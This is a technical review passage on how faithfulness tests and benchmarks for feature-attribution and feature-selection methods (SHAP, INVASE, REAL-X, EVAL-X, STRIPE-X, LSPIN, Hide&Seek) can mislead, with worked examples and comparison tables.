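Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking. A deletion curve tracks the score as features are removed one by one, most important first, and it should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts with every feature hidden and tracks the score as they are added in the same order, and it should rise quickly. For this patient, no order is best on both curves. P, Q, R is a best order for deletion, with the risk falling to 90%, 30% and 10%, but P, R, Q is better for insertion, with the risk rising to 70%, 90% and 90%.

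Another test removes one feature at a time and calculates the correlation between the features' importance scores and the resulting drops in the model's output. SHAP, when it replaces removed features with low values, gives P and Q 30 points each and R 20. Removing P or Q alone doesn't lower the output, while removing R lowers it by 20 points. The correlation is therefore −1, the worst possible, even though the scores are the exact Shapley values. A measure called infidelity instead changes several features at random and squares the difference between the output change predicted from the scores and the actual change. This can reveal joint effects, but the result depends on what kind of random changes the tester chooses.

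Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can give opposite rankings of which of two explanations is more faithful. They argue that no single test is the right one, because a list of features may mean either that the prediction depended on those features or that those features are enough to produce it, and which meaning applies has to be decided by how the explanation will be used.

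Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions, measured against an approved applicant. For the three markers, this rule would name P and Q before R. This fairly describes where the risk came from, but someone who lowered only P would still have a risk of 90%.

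All these tests also run the model on inputs unlike those it trained on. If the model's score falls when a tester blanks out part of an image, the missing part may have mattered, or the blank patch itself may have lowered the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Sara Hooker and colleagues showing that the second effect can account for all of an explanation's apparent fidelity. To avoid this, testers can fill the gap with realistic values from a generative model, but then they have to check that model too.

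A network can give the same output for a masked image and the original but compute it differently, so *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) compares the network's internal activity on the two images. It also checks whether evidence for the class appears when there is no image content, which would mean that the mask itself was producing it.

A selector can pass a test that runs the original model on the selected words by choosing misleading evidence for the right answer. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a review that says the writer's day was terrible and the film was "not great". A selector could infer from "not great" that the review is negative, then select "terrible" because it is a stronger sign of a negative review. A sentiment model would probably answer "negative" from "terrible" alone, so the selection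 would pass even though the word describes the writer's day.

### Retraining on masked data

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with unfamiliar inputs. ROAR hides the selected features in every instance, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. The new model has seen masked inputs in training, so low accuracy should mean the hidden features were important. FRESH, in the form that Puli and colleagues analyse, does the same but deletes the selected features instead of masking them.

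Puli and colleagues use three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, to show how both tests fail. The label equals *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1, and equals *b* 90% of the time when *c* is 0. A selector picks *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. The new model then receives *c* and the coin that doesn't matter, so it can only guess the label. The selector therefore gets the best possible score even though it never selects *c*.

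Retraining on the selected features instead of the remaining ones doesn't solve the problem. Jethani and colleagues point out that the new model can learn how the masks encode the class, just as the original predictor did. A new network trained on L2X's one-pixel selections could learn which pixel stands for which digit.

Puli and colleagues define encoding in terms of what the selection adds to the selected values. A selector encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

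p(y | x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ p(y | x_S).

If we know only that a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the selector selected a, then c must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9. The definition matches what Oosterhuis and colleagues call label leakage, but it doesn't cover the other kind of leakage they describe, where a selection reveals hidden features that are irrelevant to the label.

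### EVAL-X

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced alongside REAL-X, uses a separate predictor to evaluate the selections. Like REAL-X's predictor, this one trains on random masks, so it cannot learn a selector's code. It then predicts the label from the features the selector picked. This test exposed L2X's one-pixel code.

Scoring with EVAL-X can also reverse a ranking. On Syn4, INVASE had a higher AUROC than REAL-X when each used its own predictor, but with EVAL-X, INVASE scored 0.740 and REAL-X 0.774. To check EVAL-X, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each subset of features and got similar results. But EVAL-X shares a weakness with REAL-X, because both train on random masks, which rarely produce the very short selections that people want to test.

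In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues tested importance scores with the same kind of predictor. They averaged the log-probability of the true label over feature lists of different lengths and called the result the area under the inclusion curve. This measure is fair only for scores computed without the true label, because scores computed with the label can leak it.

EVAL-X tests whether the selected features are informative about the data when it trains on recorded outcomes, or about a model's predictions when it trains on that model's outputs. Neither version can show which of two matching markers a model used, so an auditor also has to run the original model on the selected features.

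### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues distinguish weak from strong detection of encoding. A test detects encoding weakly if only explanations without encoding can get its best possible score, and strongly if every explanation without encoding scores higher than every explanation with it. They prove that ROAR and FRESH do neither, and that EVAL-X detects encoding only weakly.

Weak detection isn't enough when the user limits the number of features, because the limit may make the best possible score unreachable. In the three-coin example, reaching that score takes two features, c and the coin that c points to. If the selector may show only one coin, a selector that encodes gets the highest EVAL-X score.

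STRIPE-X corrects this by subtracting a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average information that the choice of S gives about y, once x_S is known).

The information term is a mutual information, and it is zero only if the selector doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues use α = 20. The next table gives the scores for the three coins, calculated from the exact probabilities using natural logarithms.

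| What the selector shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that matters | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| only the coin that matters | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Guessing between two equally likely labels scores −0.69 here, so an explanation without encoding can't score lower. A STRIPE-X score below that therefore proves encoding, apart from estimation errors. A higher score rules out encoding only if α is large enough, and smaller leaks need a larger α. In this example, with α = 20, the proof guarantees that STRIPE-X catches leaks above about 0.035, roughly a third of the leak in the table.

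In practice, STRIPE-X has to estimate the leak by training another network, which uses the selected values, with and without the label, to predict whether the selector would choose S. STRIPE-X multiplies any error in this estimate by twenty, so a poorly trained network could make a selector appear to leak when it doesn't.

Puli and colleagues also tested the scores on images made of four patches. The colour of one patch determines which of two animal photographs the label, dog or cat, comes from. ROAR gave its top score of 0.69 both to the correct explanation and to one that showed the right photograph but hid the colour. EVAL-X scored the correct explanation highest (−0.34), but it scored the one that hid the colour (−0.41) above an honest explanation that always shows the same photograph (−0.61). STRIPE-X reversed that order, giving the honest explanation −0.61 and the one that hid the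 colour −0.87.

When REAL-X was limited to one patch per image, it showed the right photograph but hid the colour every time. It had found the switch in every instance of Syn4 to Syn6, where it could select more features. Whether REAL-X passes can therefore depend on how short an explanation the user wants.

### Explanations written by a language model

People also ask language models to explain their answers by quoting the important words. Puli and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 on artificial film reviews. Each review describes the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another. It ends with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives, so the ending determines which adjective applies to the film.

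Llama 3 had to give the sentiment of each review and select the words that mattered, including every word it had based its selection on. For a review that called a day "resplendent" and a film "hollow", it selected only "hollow". When the review ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". The model had clearly taken the instruction into account but left it out of its selection, as it did in over 70% of cases.

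The STRIPE-X score, which the researchers calculated from the five most common selections, was −2.78, far below the limit of −0.69. This is good evidence that asking for a complete list isn't enough to get one, at least for this model and prompt. Newer models may follow the instruction better than Llama 3, which dates from 2024. Puli and colleagues suggest using STRIPE-X scores to search for better prompts or to fine-tune the model.

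### LSPIN's comparison on handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues compared LSPIN with five other methods on MNIST, using several of these measures at once. They tuned every method to pick about ten of the 784 pixels. Besides accuracy, they measured:

- **Stability:** how much the explanation changes between similar images, relative to how much the images differ. Lower is better.
- **Diversity:** how little the typical pixels for different digits overlap, where 100 means no overlap.
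- **Faithfulness:** the correlation between a pixel's importance and the loss from removing it.
- **Usefulness to other models:** the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, and of k-means, which sorts images into groups without using labels. Both receive only the masked images.

| Method | Median pixels | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness | Diversity | Stability | SVM (%) | k-means (%) |
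|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on a random forest | 8 | 96.81 | 0.531 | 41.15 | 0.418 | 52.42 | 40.15 |
| L2X | 8 | 89.11 | 0.791 | 94.79 | 0.268 | 94.18 | 89.56 |
| INVASE | 11 | 85.07 | 0.864 | 13.43 | 0.162 | 69.67 | 43.02 |
| REAL-X | 10 | 96.95 | 0.885 | 80.55 | 0.415 | 94.04 | 87.94 |
| TabNet | 6 | 96.79 | 0.759 | 89.17 | 0.265 | 54.42 | 43.22 |
| LLSPIN | 7 | 98.26 | 0.950 | 99.14 | 0.294 | 98.22 | 97.50 |
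| LSPIN | 7 | 98.45 | 0.987 | 99.84 | 0.256 | 98.43 | 97.99 |
| LSPIN with stability penalty | 6 | 98.29 | 0.917 | 99.39 | 0.065 | 98.42 | 97.57 |

The accuracies aren't comparable, even though LSPIN looks best in every column. SHAP doesn't change the model it explains, so 96.81% must be the accuracy of a forest that uses all 784 pixels, and the 8 is only the number of pixels in the explanation. LSPIN's 98.45% is the accuracy of a predictor that receives a median of 7 pixels, although its gating network processes the whole image first.

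Leakage could raise LSPIN's results in every column. A selector could recognise the digit and then keep one particular pixel for each of the ten digits. The predictor would then be accurate with a single pixel. Similar images of the same digit would get the same mask, so stability would be good. Diversity would be 100, since no two digits share a pixel. Removing the selected pixel would ruin the prediction, which would help the faithfulness score. An SVM trained on the masked images could learn which pixel stands for which digit as easily as the predictor did.

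The k-means column is the clearest warning that a test can be fooled. Yang and colleagues report that k-means is right for about 55% of the full images but 97.99% of the images masked by LSPIN. They consider this encouraging, but k-means uses no labels, and hiding 99% of an image doesn't normally make the digit easier to recognise. More likely, the gating network, which did train on labels, has given each digit its own pattern of visible pixels. The diversity score of 99.84 fits this explanation.

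LLSPIN's accuracy is also suspicious. It reaches 98.26% on MNIST from seven pixels with a linear predictor, while a linear classifier usually gets only about 92% even with every pixel. Much of the recognition must therefore happen in the gating network, where the explanation doesn't show it. The selected pixels can still be meaningful, and many do lie on distinctive parts of the digits, but the table doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from their values and how much from their positions.

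A low score in the last two columns doesn't rule out encoding either. Yang and colleagues suspect TabNet of encoding because it often selects black background pixels and still predicts well, yet the SVM scored only 54.42% using its selections. If black is stored as zero, keeping a black pixel and masking it produce the same image, so the SVM can't use information encoded in the choice of black pixels. SHAP's low scores mean something different, because a forest can rely on many pixels, and the top eight may not be enough to identify a digit.

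An EVAL-X column would help separate the information in the selected features' values from the information in their positions, and STRIPE-X's information term would measure the leak directly. Training an SVM on the masks alone would be easier but less conclusive, because even without a leak, masks can predict the label if they depend on the values of the selected features.

### Which measures are worth keeping?

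Jiang and colleagues reject three of these measures in their work on ProtoGate. They object to the faithfulness correlation because a proper version would retrain the model after removing each feature, which for their biomedical data means up to 5,966 rounds of training. Without retraining, the test has the usual problem that the model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

They reject stability and diversity as tests because similar patients can need different features, and different patients can need the same ones. In Syn4, for example, two instances might differ only in X11, which is −0.01 in one and 0.01 in the other. The correct features are X1, X2 and X11 for the first and X3 to X6 and X11 for the second. The masks differ in six places, so the ratio of the change in the mask to the change in the input is √6 / 0.02, or about 122. A stability test would give the correct selector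 this poor score, but would give a perfect zero to a selector that always returned the same wrong features.

*Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also questions what counts as similar, since two inputs can be close in their numbers or appearance without the model treating them as similar. The paper proposes a new definition and generates similar inputs with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained to produce realistic data. This addresses how testers choose inputs, but a correct explanation may still have to change abruptly at a switch.

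Jiang and colleagues prefer to test whether the selected features help simpler models. On a scale from 0 to 100, ProtoGate's features raised the average result of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 35 to 79 and that of an SVM from 44 to 71. But both classifiers can use information from the masks, as they could with LSPIN. The nearest-neighbour test also nearly repeats ProtoGate's training objective, which is to bring patients with the same label together.

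Their other test uses artificial data to compare each method's rank for accuracy with its rank for finding the right features. The difference is positive when the accuracy rank is better, and they take this as a sign that the method predicts well from poor features. LSPIN had a difference of +5 on one data set, and INVASE had +6 and +5 on the other two.

A positive difference isn't reliable evidence that a method uses its masks as a code. On the data set where LSPIN scored +5, a random forest scored +3 and LASSO +2, although neither gives each instance its own mask to use as a code. A negative difference can be just as misleading. REAL-X scored −7 on the same data set because its accuracy was 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The top three accuracies were 59.0%, 58.7% and 58.7%, with standard deviations of 6 to 9 points between runs, so chance could easily have changed their order.

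## Which method finds the right features when the right answer is known?

In the most recent benchmark on Syn1 to Syn6, Hide&Seek found the right features more reliably than SHAP, L2X, INVASE or REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues, who developed Hide&Seek, ran the benchmark with the usual 10,000 training and 10,000 test samples and repeated it 20 times. The table gives the median true positive rate and false discovery rate, in percent.

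| Data set | SHAP | L2X | INVASE | REAL-X | Hide&Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 64 / 36 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn2 | 95 / 5 | 75 / 25 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 92 / 8 | 43 / 57 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 99 / 0 |
| Syn4 | 72 / 38 | 44 / 65 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 99 / 4 |
| Syn5 | 74 / 38 | 53 / 57 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 97 / 3 |
| Syn6 | 72 / 28 | 53 / 47 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 98 / 4 |

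INVASE did almost as well as Hide&Seek. The two tied on Syn1 and Syn2, and on Syn5 fewer of INVASE's selections were irrelevant. Nearly all of INVASE's misses on Syn4 to Syn6 were of the switch feature. A random forest, which selects the same features for every instance, was perfect on Syn1 to Syn3, where that is enough.

The methods differed far more in speed. Training and then explaining 10,000 instances took 2 seconds for SHAP (using the faster TreeSHAP), 3 seconds for L2X, 5 seconds for Hide&Seek, 76 seconds for REAL-X, 11 minutes for LIME and 79 minutes for INVASE. INVASE's time is partly due to its settings. Ellinson and colleagues trained it for 10,000 epochs and Hide&Seek for 500, and INVASE's networks had about 30 times as many parameters as Hide&Seek's. But when Yang and colleagues gave INVASE and LSPIN the same number of epochs and networks of the same size, INVASE's running time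 still rose much faster than LSPIN's as they added training samples.

### Where INVASE does better

Ellinson and colleagues also added 89 irrelevant features, for a total of 100. They report these results as F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of selected features that are relevant, and a perfect selection scores 100. The ensemble averages the masks of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on a random 90% of the features.

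| Data set | SHAP | REAL-X | INVASE, λ = 1.2 | INVASE, λ = 0.6 | Hide&Seek | Hide&Seek ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 14 | 48 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Syn2 | 92 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Syn3 | 88 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Syn4 | 56 | 68 | 53 | 63 | 66 | 73 |
| Syn5 | 53 | 68 | 63 | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| Syn6 | 72 | 68 | 84 | 85 | 70 | 75 |

INVASE was clearly the best on Syn6, where even SHAP scored slightly higher than a single Hide&Seek model. On Syn1, INVASE's result depended on the penalty λ. Ellinson and colleagues considered 1.2 the logical choice based on the validation data, but 0.6 gave much better selections. Someone with real data wouldn't know the right features, so they couldn't calculate an F1 score and might well choose 1.2.

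L2X scored between 2 and 10 on these data sets, close to what random selection would give. In the original INVASE experiments, L2X found 81% of the relevant features on Syn2 with 100 features. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* copies that figure, and the scores of the other methods it compares against, from the INVASE paper instead of rerunning the methods. The published results for L2X therefore differ widely on what is supposed to be the same task.

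### When features are correlated

When Ellinson and colleagues gave every pair of features the same correlation and varied it from 0 to 0.9, Hide&Seek had the highest average F1 score at every level. INVASE seems more sensitive to correlation. In the copula experiments with 100 features and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, INVASE found only 46% of the relevant features on Syn5 and 38% on Syn6. The copula method found about 90% on both, but more than 40% of the features it selected were irrelevant.

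Ellinson and colleagues also used records of 30,000 credit-card customers. They kept the real features, such as monthly bills and payments, but generated the labels with the Syn formulas, using age as the switch. The table gives F1 scores calculated from 20 runs.

| Formula | INVASE | REAL-X | Hide&Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 | 86 | 99 |
| Syn2 | 100 | 59 | 67 |
| Syn3 | 99 | 69 | 100 |
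| Syn4 | 57 | 62 | 74 |
| Syn5 | 74 | 66 | 81 |
| Syn6 | 62 | 52 | 71 |

On Syn2, INVASE selected exactly the four features in the formula, while Hide&Seek found 67% of them and REAL-X 49%. But both predicted the generated labels better, with AUROCs of 0.885 and 0.878 compared with INVASE's 0.863.

The likely reason is that the four features are bills from consecutive months, which tend to be similar. If three bills nearly determine the fourth, a method can leave the fourth out and lose almost no information. The smallest sufficient set then has fewer features than the formula, but the benchmark still counts the missing bill as an error. INVASE's perfect score on Syn2 therefore doesn't prove that it gave the best explanation.

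The same problem affects a test with real labels. Yang and colleagues used LLSPIN to tell two types of brain cell apart. Each type has one well-known marker gene, and the right answer for each cell was its own type's marker. LLSPIN had an F1 score of 99.5, while INVASE, L2X and REAL-X scored 49 or 50. But either marker is enough to separate the two types, because it is active in one and mostly inactive in the other. A method that picked the same marker for every cell would be right for half of the cells and score about 50. LLSPIN also had a reversed stability penalty that pushed it towards different genes for dissimilar cells, which is close to building the right answer into the method.

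The methods agreed more when Ellinson and colleagues used them to rank 100 genes across a set of breast-cancer samples. SHAP, INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek all ranked ESR1 and CCNB2 in the top two, and both genes have known links to the disease. L2X had neither in its top ten.

### Do the other benchmarks agree?

In 2024, Oosterhuis and colleagues tested SUWR on Syn1 to Syn6 with the same numbers of training and test samples, and averaged the results over five runs. Yang and colleagues tested LSPIN on the rules of Syn4 to Syn6 with only 2,000 samples, fewer than usual, and used about 1,700 of them for training. They also removed the randomness from the labels, so the label is always 1 when U is negative and 0 otherwise.

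The next table compares F1 scores for the Syn4 rule. The scores in the first two columns are approximate because they come from each paper's average rates.

| Method | Ellinson and colleagues | Oosterhuis and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 39 | 72 | 80 |
| INVASE | 93 | 90 | 54 |
| REAL-X | 91 | 73 | 83 |
| TabNet | – | 80 | 48 |
| The paper's own method | 97 (Hide&Seek) | 88 (SUWR) | 98 (LSPIN) |

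INVASE beats L2X by 54 points in one benchmark and loses to it by 26 in another. The two larger benchmarks gave fairly similar results for INVASE, which found about 90% of the relevant features on Syn4 and Syn6 and fewer on Syn5, with few irrelevant selections. REAL-X also found most of the relevant features in both, but 42% of its selections on Syn4 were irrelevant in the SUWR benchmark, compared with 15% in the Hide&Seek one.

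Different penalties explain some of this. On Syn4, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 for REAL-X, while Ellinson and colleagues used 0.15, and a lower penalty makes REAL-X select more features. But both used 0.15 on Syn1, where REAL-X's false discovery rates still differed, at 24% and 9%.

L2X's results vary even more. Oosterhuis and colleagues let it select only one feature on Syn1, where two matter, so it could find at most half of them. On Syn4, it found 79% of the relevant features in their test, almost the same as in the original INVASE paper, but only 44% in the Hide&Seek benchmark. When Ellinson and colleagues increased the training data to 1,000,000 samples, L2X reached 83%. Their version can evidently learn the task, but it needed far more data than L2X did elsewhere, which suggests that its settings were poor.

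INVASE's low score in the LSPIN test could come from the small sample or from the tuning. Yang and colleagues tried only five settings for INVASE, all with λ between 0.2 and 0.3, but 100 settings each for L2X and REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and found that INVASE quickly selects too few features as λ rises. LSPIN also had only five trials, with the same range of λ, but its developers may have already known that this range suited it. Tuning may not explain all of LSPIN's lead, because the lead is large. On a regression task with a three-way switch, LSPIN selected exactly the right features, while L2X had an F1 score of 61 and INVASE had 15.

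SUWR had a different advantage because Oosterhuis and colleagues limited it to exactly the number of features that matter, four on Syn2 and Syn3 and five on Syn6. They also set its penalty to zero. They write that only INVASE had a lower false discovery rate than SUWR, and only on Syn4 and Syn5. But INVASE's rate was also lower on Syn1, at 0% compared with 2.35%.

Ellinson and colleagues found that the formula for Syn3 printed in the L2X and INVASE papers differs from the one in their published code. Two papers with different printed formulas could therefore have used the same benchmark data.

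None of these three papers tests either of the others' new methods, so the results can't show whether Hide&Seek, SUWR or LSPIN is best.

### Is the comparison fair to SHAP?

Neither Oosterhuis and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran SHAP on these data sets. The evidence against SHAP comes from the Hide&Seek benchmark and the original INVASE experiments, which gave roughly similar results. On Syn4, SHAP found 72% of the relevant features in one and 65% in the other.

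Ellinson and colleagues had SHAP, LIME and L2X return five features on Syn4 to Syn6, which makes at least two selections irrelevant when only three features matter. That is true of half the Syn4 instances, so even a perfect ranking would have an average false discovery rate of 20%. SHAP's rate was 38%, so the fixed number of features accounts for about half of it. Returning three features instead lowered the rate only to 34%, while the true positive rate fell from 72% to 46%.

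Selecting a fixed number of features can't explain SHAP's results on Syn6, where five features matter for every instance, or on a test with Californian housing data. In the housing test, three of seven features matter for every instance, and longitude determines which ones. SHAP had an F1 score of 74 there, compared with 83 for both INVASE and REAL-X and 88 for Hide&Seek. SHAP had an advantage in both tests because the researchers set it to select the right number of features.

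A bigger problem is that SHAP's score depends on whether the model it explains has learned the rule. For the Syn data sets, Ellinson and colleagues tuned an XGBoost model, which is an ensemble of decision trees, and applied SHAP to it. They also tried KernelSHAP, but TreeSHAP with XGBoost did better.

On Syn1, XGBoost probably hadn't fully learned the rule. With 1,000,000 training samples, SHAP's true positive rate rose from 64% to 98%. The extra data could only have helped by improving the model, since SHAP itself doesn't learn anything.

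On Syn4 to Syn6, however, the extra data made little difference, and SHAP still found only 70% to 76% of the relevant features. The trees may have been too shallow to learn the whole rule, but SHAP can fail this test even when the model is perfect.

Suppose a model outputs the exact score U for Syn4, and we explain the earlier instance with X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X11 = −0.5. Let X3 = 2 and X4 = X5 = X6 = 1. The model outputs 2, and its average output is 0. The exact SHAP scores are:

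| Feature | SHAP score | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | +0.83 | yes |
| X2 | +0.83 | yes |
| X3 | +0.75 | no |
| X11 | −0.42 | yes |
| All others | 0 | no |

X3 gets credit because SHAP averages over every order in which we could learn the features. If we learn X3 before X11, there is still an even chance that the second formula applies. In that formula, X3² is 4 instead of its average of 1, so the expected output rises by 1.5. If we learn X3 after X11, the expected output doesn't change. X3's credit is the average of these two changes, 0.75.

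The three largest scores belong to X1, X2 and X3, so a three-feature list would include an irrelevant feature and omit the switch. The benchmark would give this list a true positive rate of 67% and a false discovery rate of 33%, even though the model and the scores are exactly right. This happens because SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, while the benchmark compares the list with the smallest sufficient set.

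SHAP's low scores are still a good reason not to treat its top features as the ones that determine each patient's label, but they are only weak evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model. Hide&Seek's high scores don't show that it could explain an existing model, because in these tests it learned from the data's own labels.

### What would a fair test need?

The simplest improvement would be to replace the trained model with the exact formula for p(y | x), which the researchers know because they wrote the rule. They could give SHAP this formula and train L2X, INVASE and Hide&Seek on its outputs. Any mistakes in SHAP's list would then come from SHAP or from the difference between its goal and the benchmark's. To test whether explanations are faithful to a model that is wrong, the researchers could train one without X11 and check that the explanations leave X11 out. None of the three benchmarks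 includes either test.

The testers should also give every method the same help. For example, they could provide the number of relevant features to every method or to none, and allow each the same number of tuning trials. They should choose settings as a user would, without looking at the correct features. Choosing them this way could change the rankings. On the 11-feature data, Ellinson and colleagues set λ to 0.1, as in the original INVASE paper. They report that choosing λ by predictive accuracy would have given 0.45 or 0.95, and worse selections.

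More varied data would also help. In Syn4 to Syn6, one independent feature always splits the instances into two equal groups. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) argues that benchmarks from the INVASE paper favour instance-wise selectors, because once a method has found the relevant features, essentially the same prediction function works whichever subset it observes. The paper adds a data set with six pairs of features, in which neither feature in a pair is informative about the label without the other.

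*Local MDI+* (2025), which introduces a way to explain tree models, uses features from real data sets. It chooses some at random to be relevant, generates the labels from them with linear and nonlinear formulas, and varies the noise and the number of samples. Using real features preserves realistic correlations, but the relevant features are the same for every instance, so the test can't show whether a method finds a switch. When features are correlated, the scoring should also accept any other list that is as short and predicts the label as well, as the credit-card bills show.

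No published comparison of SHAP, L2X and INVASE seems to meet all these conditions. The Californian housing test comes closest. It used real features and a three-way switch, and INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek had the same nine penalties to choose from. But SHAP still had to explain a trained model, and Hide&Seek's developers ran every method.

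## Does a model that limits its own inputs predict less well?

Limiting the inputs can improve predictions when there are thousands of features and few patients. With plenty of data, it may reduce accuracy slightly, or by too little for the experiments to detect.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely US defendants are to be arrested again and may use more than 130 pieces of information. A list of three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Rudin also argued that nobody should use explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be a full copy of it, so a simpler one must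 be wrong about some cases, and users can't tell which.

One argument for explaining a trained model instead is that unrestricted models still predict best. Hammer and colleagues call forests and boosted trees the dominant standard for tabular data, and Eisenberg and colleagues write that the restrictions in sparse linear models and similar methods may limit their accuracy. Another argument is practical, since a hospital that has bought a risk model usually can't retrain it, but its doctors still need reasons for the scores.

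Jiang and colleagues object that explaining a trained model can't improve its predictions, because the model has already learned from every feature. Yang and colleagues add that learning from every feature can cause overfitting when samples are scarce.

Rudin had in mind models that people can follow step by step. INVASE, LSPIN and ProtoGate limit the inputs to each prediction, but a neural network chooses those inputs. The COMPAS example is therefore only weak evidence about these three methods.

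### What a shorter list gains and loses

With unlimited data, an extra feature can't make the best possible prediction worse, because a model can learn to ignore it. With limited data, the model may fail to learn this. For linear regression, we can calculate the cost exactly. Suppose a model without an intercept fits d independent, normally distributed features to n patients, and the noise in the outcome has variance σ². If the features include all the relevant ones, the average squared error on new patients is

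σ² × [1 + d / (n − d − 1)].

With 100 patients and ten relevant features, this is 1.11σ². Adding 40 irrelevant features raises it to 2.02σ².

Dropping even a relevant feature can reduce prediction error. If the feature has variance 1 and coefficient β, dropping it adds β² to the noise variance σ² but leaves one fewer coefficient to estimate. The error falls if β² is less than σ² / (n − d − 1). With d = 50 features, that limit is σ²/49 for n = 100 patients but σ²/9,949 for n = 10,000, so selection helps less as the data grow.

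This calculation assumes that somebody chose the features in advance. A selector has to choose them using the same few patients and can easily choose badly. In a sample of 49 patients, about nine of 2,000 genes unrelated to a disease will have a correlation stronger than 0.4 with the diagnosis by chance. Selection also loses accuracy when many features are noisy measurements of the same thing. If ten genes track one process with independent errors, averaging them cuts the error variance to a tenth of what a model would get by keeping only one gene.

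Oosterhuis and colleagues measured the possible gain on all six Syn data sets. The table compares SUWR's AUROC with that of predictors trained on all eleven features or on only the relevant ones.

| Data set | Relevant features | All 11 features | Only the relevant ones | SUWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 2 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Syn2 | 4 | 0.789 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Syn3 | 4 | 0.854 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
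| Syn4 | 3 or 5 | 0.558 | 0.818 | 0.810 |
| Syn5 | 3 or 5 | 0.662 | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| Syn6 | 5 | 0.692 | 0.902 | 0.896 |

SUWR improved prediction nearly as much as perfect selection could, though the table may overstate the gain. The 0.558 for eleven features on Syn4 is the same figure Yoon reports for 100 features, even though a network should find the rule more easily among eleven.

### Two benchmarks, two rankings

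Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods on six small data sets. Three contain newsgroup posts, with words as features, and three contain gene measurements. The next table gives the accuracy in percent on four of them, with the number of features used in brackets, and ranks based on all six.

| Method | BASEHOCK (posts) | RELATHE (posts) | PCMAC (posts) | PBMC (blood cells) | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
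| LLSPIN | 91.6 (4) | 82.0 (11) | 81.5 (3) | 90.4 (18) | 1 |
| LSPIN | 89.4 (3) | 80.6 (3) | 78.5 (3) | 88.7 (15) | 4.5 |
| REAL-X | 89.8 (5) | 80.6 (3) | 81.0 (6) | 83.4 (24) | 5 |
| XGBoost | 90.4 (45) | 76.8 (32) | 83.9 (43) | 76.6 (64) | 6 |
| LASSO | 74.5 (34) | 58.7 (18) | 68.1 (21) | 90.3 (31) | 6.5 |
| Plain network | 56.5 (4,862) | 55.4 (4,322) | 54.4 (3,289) | 61.6 (2,000) | 12.5 |

These results seem to strongly support selection. LLSPIN, the version of LSPIN with a linear predictor, performs best overall using a handful of features, while a plain neural network given every feature performs close to chance on the newsgroup posts.

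Jiang and colleagues got a very different result when they compared 17 methods on seven biomedical data sets, each with 62 to 200 samples and 2,000 to 5,966 features. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged across classes.

| Method | Average rank | Mean accuracy (%) | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoGate | 2.00 | 82.6 | 76 to 469 |
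| Plain network | 3.86 | 81.8 | all |
| LASSO | 5.00 | 81.1 | 371 to 5,435 |
| REAL-X | 5.86 | 80.4 | not given |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 6.43 | 79.1 | 30 to 1,150 |
| LSPIN | 8.29 | 76.7 | 565 to 2,120 |

In this benchmark, the plain network ranks second and LSPIN ranks well below it. LLSPIN, which ranked first in the other benchmark, has an average rank of 9.00 in this one. The two benchmarks share only two data sets, colon and TOX-171.

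| Method | Colon, LSPIN paper | Colon, ProtoGate paper | TOX-171, LSPIN paper | TOX-171, ProtoGate paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 81.5 (2,000) | 80.0 (2,000) | 62.6 (5,748) | 94.5 (5,748) |
| LASSO | 81.5 (24) | 79.4 (371) | 87.7 (49) | 91.9 (2,951) |
| LSPIN | 71.5 (1) | 81.3 (1,044) | 90.3 (1) | 83.5 (1,979) |
| LLSPIN | 83.8 (7) | 79.4 (1,312) | 92.6 (6) | 81.7 (1,999) |

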